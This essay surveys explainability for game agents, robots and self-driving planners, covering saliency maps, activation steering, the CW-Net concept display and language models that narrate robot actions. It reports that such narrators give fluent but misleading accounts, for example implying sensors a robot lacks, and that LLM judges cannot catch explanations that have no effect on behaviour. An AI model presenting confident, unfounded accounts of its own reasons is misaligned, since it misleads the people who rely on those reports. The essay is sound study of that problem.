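Saliency maps raise the same problem, because people tend to read a highlighted area of an image as the reason for a decision. Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such readings for agents that learn to play video games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball through to score quickly. Saliency maps that highlighted the area around the gap had encouraged the view that agents learn to aim for it. When the researchers moved the gap, the highlighting did not reliably move with it. They concluded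 that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but not for explaining it.

A map can be computed correctly and still fail this test. It shows only where a change in the pixels would alter the network's output. The viewer adds the explanation about gaps and strategy, and moving the gap tests that explanation.

Other researchers look for meaningful patterns inside the network and alter them directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues matched parts of a model's internal activity to words, found patterns related to speed and direction, and strengthened them while the robot was running. The robot's movements changed accordingly, in simulation and on a physical arm. This is stronger evidence than a highlighted picture because the experimenters manipulated the supposed cause. It shows that strengthening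 a pattern can influence movement, but not how much the pattern contributed to any ordinary movement. Someone would also have to turn the patterns into a display before a user could read them.

### A self-driving car with concepts built in

Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published CW-Net (short for Concept-Wrapper Network) in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes it as a module placed in the middle of a car's existing planner, the network that decides where the car goes next. The module converts the planner's internal signals into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use these scores to choose a path, and the driver sees them on a screen. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled examples.

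A message on this screen can't be like Robot B's, because the policy uses the concept scores to turn camera input into actions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that driving ability differed from that of leading planners by under 1%.

The researchers trained the wrapped planner to imitate the original one, so its explanations are true of the wrapped planner and only indirectly of the original. A concept's name can also mislead, even if its score affects how the car drives. If the score for "close to cyclist" also rises for pushchairs, the display will reflect the computation accurately but give the driver a false idea of what triggers it. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the paper's supplementary results include errors in recognising concepts.

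The road tests still show that the display can be useful. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, which disproved the driver's explanation and fit the one on the screen. To confirm the screen's explanation, they would also have to suppress the score for stopped vehicles and see the car drive on.

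In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the score for cyclists stayed low. The car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up this experimental planner to receive that information. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. The driver had attributed a person's reason for stopping to the car, which is belief projection about a cause instead of an action. The display made the driver more careful around the cyclist, but it could not identify the real cause of the stop because CW-Net does not explain the emergency system. The researchers worked out the cause afterwards.

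The team tested the explanations with a safety driver on the track and in two online studies. One online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, according to The Rundown. The other analysed 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. The study of 99 people used recordings from a car driven by a person, so it is weaker evidence about anticipating a car that drives itself. Neither online study measured whether drivers intervened in time or had fewer crashes, and the researchers acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen.

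### Language models that describe a robot from outside

Many robots now talk through a general-purpose language model that has no part in controlling them. The model composes its answers from a prompt about the robot and perhaps a log of the robot's actions. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, warn that these answers can be fluent but misleading, for example by implying that the robot can perceive something it has no sensor for. They examined the prompts in ten published systems and found that nine defined who the robot was supposed to be, but none specified what it could sense or do. A model with such a prompt has to guess whether the robot saw the mud, and users can't tell from the answer's wording that it is a guess.

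Error rates depend heavily on what information the language model can look up. Besch and colleagues' system could look up the assistive arm's recorded beliefs, and it made fewer mistakes once it also had a glossary. Nguyen and colleagues studied driving models that write their own text. They found that ORION's text mentioned things that were not there in 60% to 72% of pedestrian scenarios, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models.

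These results measure whether a text agrees with a record or a scene, not how often a language model misstates the cause of an action. That rate is harder to measure because a neural policy doesn't come with a list of true causes to check explanations against. An outside model that has only the robot's behaviour must infer reasons from actions, much like a human observer, and the reasons it has learned best are the ones people give.

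Researchers face a version of this problem when they use language models as judges. Karnik and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to judge whether a driving text was correct, and measured an improvement of 14 percentage points from their monitor. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, on a sample of 100 scenes, the improvement was 12 points from a lower baseline. In Foutter and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of items. Such agreement is reassuring about whether a text suits the scene, but a judge that has only the scene, the text and the path cannot detect a car like Robot B, whose text suits the scene perfectly but has no effect on the path.

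### Explanations that match what people expect

A fluent explanation that gives the reason a person would have had for the same action might strengthen belief projection. There is a plausible mechanism for this effect, but no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

Suppose the owner of a delivery robot thinks there is a 70% chance that it avoids mud for the same reasons a person would. The robot takes a detour around some mud, and a language model explains that the robot wanted to keep its wheels clean. The owner assumes that such a message would appear 90% of the time if the robot reasoned like a person, and 10% of the time if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the owner's confidence rises from 70% to about 95%. But if the language model would have written much the same message about any robot that went around mud, the message is no evidence of how this robot reasons, and the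 owner's confidence should have stayed at 70%.

Some earlier findings suggest the same. People will be least critical of written explanations that fit their projection if they judge these explanations the way Yang and colleagues think people judge saliency maps, or the way Narayan's learners judged tests.

The cyclist test suggests that an explanation tied to the planner can make drivers question their natural assumptions. A low score on a screen was enough to do this, but the test involved only one driver and an unusually revealing fault. A message written to sound reasonable would more likely have mentioned the cyclist.
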